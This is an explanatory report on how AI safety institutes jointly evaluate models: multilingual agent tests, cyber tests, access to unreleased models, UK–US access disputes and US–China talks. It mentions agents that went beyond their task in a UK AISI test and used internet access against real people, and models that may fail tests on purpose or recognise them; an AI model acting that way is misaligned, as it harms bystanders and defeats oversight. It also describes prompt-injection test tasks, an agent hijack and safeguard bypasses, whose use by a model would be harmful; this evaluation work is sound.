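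The judge models did worse at grading agents than they had at grading chatbots. Model C disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of records and Model D on 23 to 41 per cent, depending on the language. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and both judges classed the request as harmless. The judges were usually more lenient than the human graders, though in Mandarin they were stricter.

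Overall pass rates can hide this disagreement completely. The counts below are calculated from percentages the Japanese institute reported for the stronger agent's work in English.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Passes according to people | Passes according to one judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Harmless request with a hidden instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless request that could go wrong | 25 | 17 | 17 |
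| All | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The judge model's verdicts differed from people's on at least 30 of the 156 tasks. The totals still matched because the model was too lenient towards harmful requests and too strict about hidden instructions, and the two errors cancelled out.

#### How much 156 tasks can show

For an agent that passes 40 per cent of 156 tasks, the standard error of the pass rate is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 156), or 3.9 percentage points, so the 95 per cent margin of error is about 8 points either way. If the results in two languages were independent, the margin on the difference between them would be about 11 points. Model A's lead over Model B in English, 57 per cent to 24, is far too large to be chance. Model A's drop to 47 per cent in Farsi could be chance, and a ranking of all nine languages would be mostly noise.

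Every language used the same tasks, so the results were not really independent, and comparing them task by task can reveal more. The Korean institute did this for 239 pairs of results in English and Korean. The agent passed in both languages in 62 pairs, failed in both in 118, passed only in English in 50 and passed only in Korean in nine. If language made no difference, the 59 pairs with different results should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split as lopsided as 50 to 9 less than once in a million. Something about the Korean version made passing harder. It could have been weaker safeguards, tools that broke in translation or stricter grading, but the counts don't show which.

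Breaking the results into smaller groups is riskier. Thirteen of the fraud tasks contained a hidden instruction. The Kenyan graders reported that the stronger agent passed all 13 in Kiswahili. The Japanese institute reported that it passed four in English and three in Japanese. The graders probably applied the rules differently, or the agent failed to understand the hidden instruction in Kiswahili and so did not obey it. Either is more likely than the agent being so much safer in Kiswahili. The institutes also ran each combination of agent and language only once, so they could not measure how much the results would vary between runs.

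### The cybersecurity strand

Britain led the other half of the July exercise, which measured how well agents could hack. The British, Australian and EU institutes tested two openly released models, E and F, on two sets of puzzles, 119 in all, in which the agent must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the records. The United States did not take part, but the testers used CAISI's version of the harder set.

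All three institutes first ran the same baseline test to check that their set-ups matched. It allowed ten attempts at each puzzle and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (a token is a word or part of a word). Each institute then changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Rewording the instructions did not help, and doubling the token limit barely increased the number of puzzles solved. The choice of puzzles mattered far more. In one comparison, Model E solved about two-thirds of the easier set and a tenth of the harder one.

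The records were more informative than the scores because both models failed nearly all the harder puzzles, but in different ways. Model E tended to repeat itself until it ran out of tokens, and in 55 per cent of its attempts examined, it restated essentially the same plan twice in a row. Model F stopped early in about 40 per cent of its failures. This difference would matter to a government worried about persistent attackers.

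Some of the failures were the testers' fault. In one puzzle, the testers told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which ruined four attempts out of ten. Searches for error messages suggested that faults in the test environment had affected 13 per cent of Model E's failures and 40 per cent of Model F's. The testers believe a better model could have worked around these faults, but they accept that the scores may be too low.

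The report's list of key findings also swaps the results for two models, and UK AISI repeats the error in its summary. The analysis shows that Model E got worse as the testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, while Model F hardly changed. The models are anonymous, so the error probably misled nobody about a real product, but it shows that involving many institutes doesn't guarantee that any of them will check the summary.

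### What the institutes needed one another for

A single well-funded laboratory could have found the misnamed file or worked out how many tokens to allow, but other problems became apparent only because people from several countries were judging the same material.

One difficulty was that the right answer can depend on national law. Some prompts in the February exercise tested whether a model would help to infringe copyright, and one of them concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute, which graded the Cantonese answers, pointed out that copyright in Eliot's work had expired in Canada in 2016, 50 years after his death. The poem is still protected in Britain, where the term is 70 years. Helping someone to reproduce it could therefore be acceptable in Canada but not in Britain. A shared scoring rule does not solve this unless the testers also agree on whose law applies.

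Politeness caused a similar difficulty. Vij and colleagues found that models tended to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where they would seem rude. In Cantonese and Farsi, the models sometimes refused by steering the user towards something legal without saying no. An automatic grader that looked for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would count some of these refusals as compliance.

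In the July exercise, both agents handled harmless requests containing hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, so pass rates alone would have suggested that they were safer in Farsi. Canada's Farsi speakers read the records and concluded that the agents were probably less able to follow the hidden instructions in Farsi, rather than more careful. When the agents did start on something harmful, they often finished it in English but only got halfway in Farsi. The Canadians expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

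Translators also had to know what is normal in each place. Farsi and Hindi speakers usually leave the names of tools in English, so translating those names would have made the test less realistic. For the Hindi version, Singapore replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service that appeared in some of Kenya's tasks, with an Indian equivalent. The graders also disagreed about what counts as harm, for example whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Companies could hire native speakers to find such problems, but governments that want to rely on each other's results need to settle them together.

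### From tests to written guidance

In February 2026 the Network published eight points on which its members agreed. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains them. The July 2025 exercise came earlier, so it was not bound by these points, but comparing it with them gives an idea of how demanding they are.

| Point of consensus | The July 2025 exercise |
|---|---|
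| Decide what the evaluation is for | Yes, to study test methods |
| Be open about methods, so that others can repeat the test | Partly, since the models are anonymous |
| Choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its normal performance, and set it up accordingly | Mostly, though one strand used a deliberately simple set-up |
| Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts | Yes, which is how testers found the faulty puzzles |
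| Report each evaluation separately | Yes, for the two strands |
| Make the main findings clear to non-specialists | Clear, but wrong about temperature |
| Give the uncertainty, and make the test realistic | The cyber strand gave margins; the language strand relied on single runs |
| Consider different languages and cultures | Yes for fraud and leaks |

Few competent testers would object to any of these points. The members left harder questions open, including which dangers to test first, how much to publish about a dangerous capability, and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. The agreement can still help institutes compare results, because one institute can now cite an agreed principle when it asks another for its settings and margin of error.

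The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. The document is for outside evaluators who want to run existing automated tests. It recommends that they define precisely what they want to measure, and check whether a benchmark has become too easy or whether the model has already seen the questions in training. It also recommends comparing an automatic grader's verdicts with people's on a representative sample, and the Network's own trouble with judge models supports that advice.

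To get comparable results from joint tests, evaluators should always grade different models' answers in the same way, but they don't always have to use the same prompt. A prompt that suits one model may confuse another, and using it for both would then underestimate what the second model can do. If the purpose is to learn what each model can do, evaluators may need to find the best prompt for each. Governments therefore have to agree on the purpose of a test before they can decide what to keep the same across models.

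The document does not cover agents in any depth. It omits red-teaming, tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, and measures of how a model tends to behave. It also doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret results, such as how to judge whether a pass rate of 46 per cent is good enough for a bank. These gaps include the main subjects of both the February and July 2025 exercises.

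The omissions are understandable. New evaluators will probably start with automated tests, many of the same practices apply to agents, and the document refers readers to other guides on some of the missing topics. Ten governments would also find it much harder to agree on how safe a system must be. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to work next on further guidance, particularly on agents.

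Three institutes have published answers to the open questions. Singapore's institute discusses how to test whole systems in realistic conditions. Canada's argues for as much openness as possible, except about things like datasets on biological weapons. France's advises evaluators with little money to ask first which decision a test could change, and to start with a cheap test.

The United States has had more influence on this guidance than on the recent tests. It took no part in the July exercise, but the Network's document builds on an American one, and NIST says the February consensus reflects much of CAISI's work. Writing the guidance may be an easier way to shape how other countries test than labelling thousands of records.

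By October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no published exercise after the one in July 2025. The members may have run tests without publishing them. If they have not, the Network has gone more than a year without a joint test, and agents have changed a great deal in that time.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

A member can take part in a joint test without being able to run one. In a November 2026 study, Adan and colleagues used the reports of all three exercises to record what each member did. They separated control over a test's design (who chooses the harms, tasks and scoring) from control over the resources it needs, such as computers and access to models.

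| Members | Led all or part | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the UK | All three exercises | All three | All three |
| Japan and the US | One | One | One |
| Australia | None | Two | Two |
| France | None | Two | One |
| South Korea | None | One | One |
| Kenya | None | One | None |
| EU | None | None | One |
| Canada | None | None | None |

Every member except Singapore and the UK has a recorded role in only two of the exercises.

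Singapore and Britain dominated the joint tests, much as the theory of small groups would predict. Kenya, the only African member, moved from grading Kiswahili answers in February 2025 to writing new tasks in July. It was one of four institutes that contributed substantially to the design of the July exercise without leading it, and the only one of the four with no record of running a model. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks and supplied the rules for scoring them. The study therefore concludes that Kenya gained a say in the content of the test but not the means to repeat it.

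Canada did not run any models either, and it is a rich country with plenty of AI researchers, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps both institutes preferred to do other work. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that published reports cannot show whether a member chose its role or had to accept it, and that the reports may omit some roles. They also acknowledge that their definitions partly create the link they find between controlling infrastructure and being independent, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

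One of their arguments is weaker. They observe that the judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in July, so the scoring tools did worst in the languages of those with the least control over the tools. They do not claim that the lack of control caused the poor results, and the evidence suggests another cause. Singapore, which ran the tests, was responsible for the Hindi analysis. In the February exercise, the judge model did worst in Japanese, the language of one of the leaders, and Kiswahili was not among the six languages in which it disagreed with people more than 5 per cent of the time. A shortage of training data in some languages and differences between graders would explain the pattern at least as well.

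Kenya also gained from the exercises in ways it would have struggled to achieve alone. Its staff worked on two large evaluations and are named as authors of both reports. They contributed their own fraud tasks to a test that eight other institutes used, and they learned how two models behave in Kiswahili. Other members benefited from Kenya's participation too, since none had a comparable reason to employ Kiswahili-speaking testers.

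Kenya could now repeat some parts of the work more easily than others. Running 156 tasks once in one language is a small job, the testing platform is free, and one of the two agents was open to anyone. But the cyber tests could use almost 3 billion tokens for one model at one setting, because they allow ten attempts at each of 119 puzzles and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Even with a free platform, Kenya would have to pay for those tokens and for staff to maintain the platform after the exercise ends.

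Adan and colleagues propose that every participant should have direct access to the models and lead the work, including the scoring, on at least one kind of harm. For example, Kenya could write the tasks and the scoring rule for mobile payment fraud, and all the other institutes could use them in their own languages. Kenya would then have run part of the joint test, and the Network would keep a common test with comparable results, which it would lose if each institute wrote rules only for its own language.

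## Who gets to test unreleased models

The Network's joint tests seem to have used models that had already been released, so testers could only warn people about models they might already be using. A government that wants to find dangers earlier needs access before release, which requires the developer's consent. In 2026 the British government learned that it might also need the US government's consent.

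### Levels of access

At the lowest level of access, testers use the same public interface as any customer. They can learn what an ordinary user could get the model to do and how well its safeguards hold, but much less about what the model could do if someone broke those safeguards.

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 60 per cent of attempts, but its safeguards block 95 per cent of requests. A customer who sent 100 requests would see about three successes. She could estimate the model's ability only from the five requests that got through, with a standard error of about 22 percentage points. With the safeguards off, she could use all 100, and the standard error would fall to about 5 points.

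For this reason, some developers give governments a version without safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes one such test, which UK AISI published on 1 December. The institute built a simulated company network and told OpenAI's models to take control of its research computers. Safeguards that refused this request would have ended the test almost at once. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The result doesn't show that the models could break into a well-defended company, because the network had no human defenders and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended.

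The next level is the internal reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Customers often see only a summary. The full text can help testers tell whether a model cannot solve a problem or is failing on purpose, and it can show that the model has recognised the task as a test. This evidence is imperfect because the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

The deepest access is a copy of the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Testers with the weights can run the model on their own computers without the developer seeing their questions. They can also retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, study its internal activity, and repeat a test on the same version a year later.

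| Access | What testers can find | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary user could get the model to do | Little, except early news of an unreleased product |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do when nothing blocks it | Misuse by testers or intruders |
| Internal reasoning | Signs of deliberate failure or of recognising a test | Rivals training their own models on the text |
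| Weights | Hidden abilities and internal workings | Theft of the entire model |

A developer can mix kinds of access, for example by switching off the safeguards but withholding the model's reasoning. The length of access also matters, because two days of full access may be less useful than a month with the public interface.

### Britain and the United States up to 2025

Besides the joint test on a public model described earlier, the agreement that the American and British institutes signed in April 2024 covered shared access to models, according to UK AISI. But companies owned the models, so each institute first had to obtain them from the developers.

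Britain gained access to unreleased models before the United States did. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the Americans under the April agreement. The American institute obtained similar access two months later. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the two companies agreed to provide major models before and after release, and that the institute planned to work with its British counterpart when giving them feedback. The agreements were not legally binding.

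That autumn the institutes jointly tested two models before their release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both tests covered biology, hacking and software development, and the Claude test also covered safeguards. Each institute used its own tasks, unlike the members of the Network, who ran one common test. Each also compared the new model with models already available.

Claude ranked slightly behind the best comparison model in the American institute's hacking tests but ahead of it in the British institute's. In the American tests, Claude solved 13 of 40 public puzzles and the best comparison model solved 14. The British used a different set of puzzles, partly their own, and Claude solved 36 per cent of the apprentice-level ones, compared with 29 per cent for the best comparison model. A government that saw only the American figures might have concluded that Claude was slightly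 behind, although a difference of one puzzle in 40 means almost nothing. Both institutes also tried to get past Claude's safeguards, and the Americans succeeded in most cases with methods that were already public.

The o1 result was clearer, though not conclusive. The model solved 18 of the 40 American puzzles, including every puzzle that any comparison model had solved and three in cryptography that none had. That was four more than the best comparison model solved. If two equally good models differed on four puzzles, the same model would solve all four one time in eight. The institutes warned that they had worked with limited time and resources.

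Both institutes changed their names and missions in 2025. In February, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would focus on the most serious risks rather than bias or freedom of speech, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. In June, the Trump administration also dropped "Safety" and renamed the American institute CAISI. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that its new tasks included promoting American competitiveness, looking for hidden flaws in foreign models and resisting excessive regulation by foreign governments.

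Cooperation on testing survived these changes. In September 2025, OpenAI described how both institutes had tested its products. CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a system that uses a computer on the user's behalf, and combined them with another trick to take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. It gave the British institute versions of its models with some safeguards removed, as well as the reasoning of its safety monitors, and received more than a dozen reports of flaws. The institutes' new missions may even have helped, because both governments still wanted to know about hacking and biological weapons, though they no longer agreed on much else in AI policy.

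The American institute then weakened. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The institute has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the two institutes still test together.

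### The dispute of 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off all foreign access to a model. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) gives the dates. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

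In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. It had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public could not check what was in it about allies.

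Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and did not give it to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

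On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* adds that the request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The senior US official said that Washington wanted to secure American systems first, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

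On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Rozen relayed the story for Reuters but had no immediate response from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech that the government had been working with Washington and the developers "to retain access", according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He said that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

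| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI | Letter from the institute's director |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request | Two unnamed sources; later an unnamed British official |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports the reversal | The Telegraph |
| 12 October | Narayan says that UK AISI is testing the latest models | The minister's own statement |

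Mythos 5.1 is the only model that UK AISI has publicly acknowledged missing, and the link between its absence and the White House request is an inference. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico story, quotes Anthropic's statement that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad, which is consistent with the story but doesn't prove it. The British review of GPT-6 Astra seems slightly at odds with the official's claim that the policy covered every new frontier model, though the American review may have finished before the British one began.

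The evidence for the reversal is also incomplete. Google was not one of the two companies in Politico's report, so British access to Gemini is weak evidence about the request. The December results on GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence that UK AISI has extensive access to OpenAI's models, but they don't show that it had Astra before release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access, and Narayan kept to that position by saying "retain".

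Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last. He said anyone reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit, but he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest generation of models.

### Dependence between close allies

Common interests do not guarantee access to unreleased models. Britain and the United States have more interests in common than almost any other two countries, yet Britain has not always had access.

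These common interests make an ally less likely to leak, but they don't entitle it to see everything immediately. A model that finds software flaws threatens American systems until someone fixes those flaws, and each additional party that has the model adds at least a little risk. Washington could avoid that risk by making Britain wait, and the reason the American official gave did not involve British carelessness.

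An ally that has to wait for the American review to finish can lose most of the benefit of testing before release. If a developer finishes a model four weeks before launch and the American review takes three, the British have one week to test it. If the review ran a week over, the model would already be public when they started.

Washington could impose this burden because Britain depends on American developers much more than they depend on Britain. Britain has the larger institute, with more than a hundred technical experts according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it. American developers would lose a useful outside check if Britain stopped testing, but UK AISI would lose its main subject of study if they stopped supplying models. The AUKUS partners depend on each other more evenly,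 since each contributes data, vehicles or test ranges that the others want.

The American side also had more than one decision-maker. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that, about six months before October, the Commerce Secretary had invited the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISSI. If both reports are right, the official whose office asked for the delay was also helping to run Britain's partner institute, and good relations between technical staff would have offered little protection.

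Close ties may still have helped Britain recover its access. The Telegraph reported the reversal 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, and Narayan credited talks at the United Nations and a gathering of developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. Few countries could have raised the matter in both places so quickly. But the companies may also have wanted the British tests, and there is no obvious case of a less closely allied country losing similar access to compare with Britain's.

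### Britain's agreements with Australia and Canada

Britain has made agreements with other close allies, but they cover less than its agreement with the United States. In May 2026 it signed a memorandum with Australia, which was setting up its own institute. UK AISI says the two countries agreed to collaborate on best practice in evaluation and share research findings. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reports that the agreement also includes joint research and staff exchanges.

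Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership in October 2026. The text, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer published, provides for regular exchanges on frontier models' capabilities and evaluation methods. The two governments will share sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels". They will also explore coordinated evaluations but have not yet promised any.

| Agreement | Models | Findings | Staff |
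|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US, April 2024 | Joint tests and shared access | Shared research insights | Transfers |
| UK–Australia, May 2026 | No stated access to unreleased models | Shared research findings | Exchanges |
| UK–Canada, October 2026 | Coordinated evaluations to explore | Regular exchanges, with Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports | Exchanges to explore |

The Five Eyes channels let governments share test findings that are too sensitive to publish. The intelligence partnership already has secure networks, cleared staff and rules about who may read what. If UK AISI found that a model could break into software that Canadian power stations use, it could send Canada the details through these channels. Canada could then repair the software without having the model.

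However, Canada would be relying on Britain's test, and Britain on American companies, so a delay in Washington would also delay what Canada and Australia learned. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the British prime minister's plan, announced in late November, to open the institute's expertise to more countries. Many of them would benefit, but if Britain lost access again, those without other sources would all lose early warning at the same time.

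### Companies testing each other

Developers could also test one another's models. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to do so. Each company would access the other's commercially available models through an API, and neither would keep the data. The talks were still going on as of 22 September.

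In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic's staff found, among other things, that most of the models from both companies were too ready to agree with users. Engineers at a rival company know where to look for faults because they build such models themselves, and they have no reason to understate what they find.

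Companies that test a rival's model have reasons to exaggerate its faults or to learn from its answers how to improve their own products, which may be why the proposed agreement bars them from keeping data. The agreement would also cover only models already on sale, so governments could use the results to check their own findings but would get no warning before a model's release.

### Security and commercial secrecy

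Each outside tester given access to an unreleased model is another target for thieves. The risk is greatest when testers hold the weights, since a thief who copies them can remove the safeguards and keep the model for good. It is lower when testers use the model over a network, because the developer can monitor their access and cut it off.

Testers can also cause harm by accident. During one of UK AISI's hacking evaluations, AI agents went beyond their task and used their internet access against real people. The institute reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, and it resumed most of the work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). American developers had similar accidents that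 summer, so the episode supports tightening security at every testing site more than it supports excluding the British.

Companies have commercial worries too. Testers may learn a launch date or a new ability months before competitors do, and some of them will later work for those competitors. A rival that obtained a model's full reasoning could use it to train its own model. Confidentiality rules and limits on staff moving to other companies reduce these risks but don't remove them.

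Secrecy also makes it hard to notice when an institute loses access. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models of four companies before release. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the government's reply that it gave no "running commentary" on models under test. The government could publish after each launch whether the institute had the model beforehand, and for how many days, and still protect companies' launch plans.

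### Making access harder to withdraw

One remedy is to require access by law. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model in some investigations, through an interface or other technical means. This power mainly covers models on the European market, so it is of limited use before release. Britain has no equivalent. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that his October speech contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

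Parliament could require developers to let UK AISI test a model before selling it in Britain, but it could not cancel an American order like the one in June. A company that couldn't comply with both would probably keep the model out of Britain, so British testers still wouldn't be able to test it.

Even without an American order, Britain would have limited bargaining power alone. If it accounted for 4 per cent of a developer's sales and insisted on four weeks of testing before launch, the developer could launch on time everywhere else and lose 4 per cent of four weeks' sales, or about 0.3 per cent of its annual sales. If ten countries of the same size made the same demand together, the loss would be about 3 per cent. They would need to accept one another's tests, though, or the developer would face ten separate delays.

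Britain may be reluctant to join such a group. It has the best-funded institute and now, apparently, its own understanding with Washington, which it might endanger by bargaining alongside others. The other countries need British expertise more than Britain needs their support, though another withdrawal could change that.

A more modest approach would be for Britain to negotiate directly with Washington. In a University of Surrey paper, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski recommend access guarantees between governments and want Britain to list the loss of frontier AI on its national risk registers. Their paper covers Britain's use of AI in general, but such guarantees would suit testing well. The two governments could agree, for example, that an American review would delay British access by no more than ten days. A future president could break that promise, but would have to do so openly.

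Testing on the developer's premises would deal with the fear of theft. British staff could work in a secure room in San Francisco, on the company's computers, and take home only an agreed report. They might get deeper access, since the weights would never leave the building. Rai reports that OpenAI has said it would support giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

The June order exposes a weakness in this plan, because it barred foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. A British tester in Anthropic's office would have lost access along with everyone in London. When the Commerce Department let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, its letter had to cover their foreign employees explicitly, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* shows. Any agreement on testing at a developer's offices would need similar wording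 for visiting government staff. Otherwise Britain would have to send its test questions to American officials and rely on them to run the tests and report the results.

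## Joint evaluation between rivals

Even close allies such as Britain and the United States have had trouble agreeing on when one could test the other's models. The United States and China are rivals whose armed forces prepare for a possible war over Taiwan. But neither government wants an AI accident or a system its makers can no longer control to cause a disaster or start that war. Is this one large common interest enough for them to evaluate anything together?

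Rivals can probably agree on test methods, and perhaps test models that neither has to hide. They are much less likely to test each other's secret systems.

### An unofficial text on military testing

In December 2024, American, Indian, European and Chinese experts finished a list of 22 practices for testing military AI. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes nearly two years of discussion and redrafting. The talks were "track 2", meaning the participants did not represent their governments. They were academics and former officials who had worked in the armed forces, diplomacy, intelligence, computer science, business and law. Russians also took part in earlier meetings, but CNAS does not list them among the experts who completed the text.

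The organisers wanted to find out whether the delegations could agree at all on how to test weapons and related systems. The delegations' unofficial status probably made this easier, since an official who accepts a testing rule may have to find the money for it, while a professor does not. It also means no government has to follow any of the 22 practices.

The full text, *AI MILITARY MODEL PRACTICES FOR TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), is more specific than most official declarations. Like the Political Declaration, it calls for testing throughout a system's service and special care with systems that keep learning. The experts also want militaries to retest a system before moving it to a different environment. The text says test plans should state how much testers will rely on simulation and how they will check that it is realistic. It also says testers should find out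 how well human operators can supervise the system in operational conditions.

The experts suggest that governments agree on which serious accidents require an investigation, how investigators should handle classified information and how much to disclose. They leave open whether an investigation should ever go beyond the country concerned. They also ask states to publish parts of their testing process where security allows, such as the criteria for deciding how rigorous a test must be, but they do not ask anyone to publish results.

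The experts also avoided numbers. Under their text, militaries must keep the errors of generative AI in weapon control and critical decision support within "negligible limits", which they must specify and test. One military could allow one error in a million, another could allow one in a hundred, and both could claim to comply. The text does not provide for joint tests, exchanges of test data or inspections. The experts only ask governments to consider whether any practice should become binding and whether the UN should have a role.

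American and Chinese specialists can therefore agree on what good testing looks like, at least when nobody has to act on it. Officials could reasonably use the specialists' text as a first draft, but there is no public sign that either government has adopted it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a useful signal but probably changed no plans, since the United States had adopted the same policy two years earlier.

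The American and Chinese governments agreed to start a regular dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that argument too, which gives them good reason to disclose little in the talks.

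The September talks were to be the first on AI under the Trump administration, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The two presidents then agreed to the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to a separate channel for warning each other about AI incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed both, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House gave no date for opening it.

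A working US-China channel for AI incidents would need a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Triolo thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that entered a Chinese website without permission but did no damage would trigger a warning under Triolo's criterion but not Chan's.

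| Date | Agreement | Evidence | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Official accounts of the meeting | How either side could check |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and an incident channel | Announcements by both governments | Which incidents count and what each side would disclose |
| November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's account | Which operations are "major" and what a human must do |
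| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump's account | What the guardrails are |

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described an understanding on military decisions that covers much more than nuclear weapons, but it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump announced the guardrails the day after the meeting without giving details, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. Asked what minimal safeguards would involve, he told an interviewer that the two leaders had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

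Contacts between the two armed forces have been more regular. A group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2–3 November, and another on dangerous encounters met in Shanghai on 18–20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The militaries were also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, though disagreements within the American government had slowed it. These officials already know how to discuss accidents with a rival, although they do not test AI.

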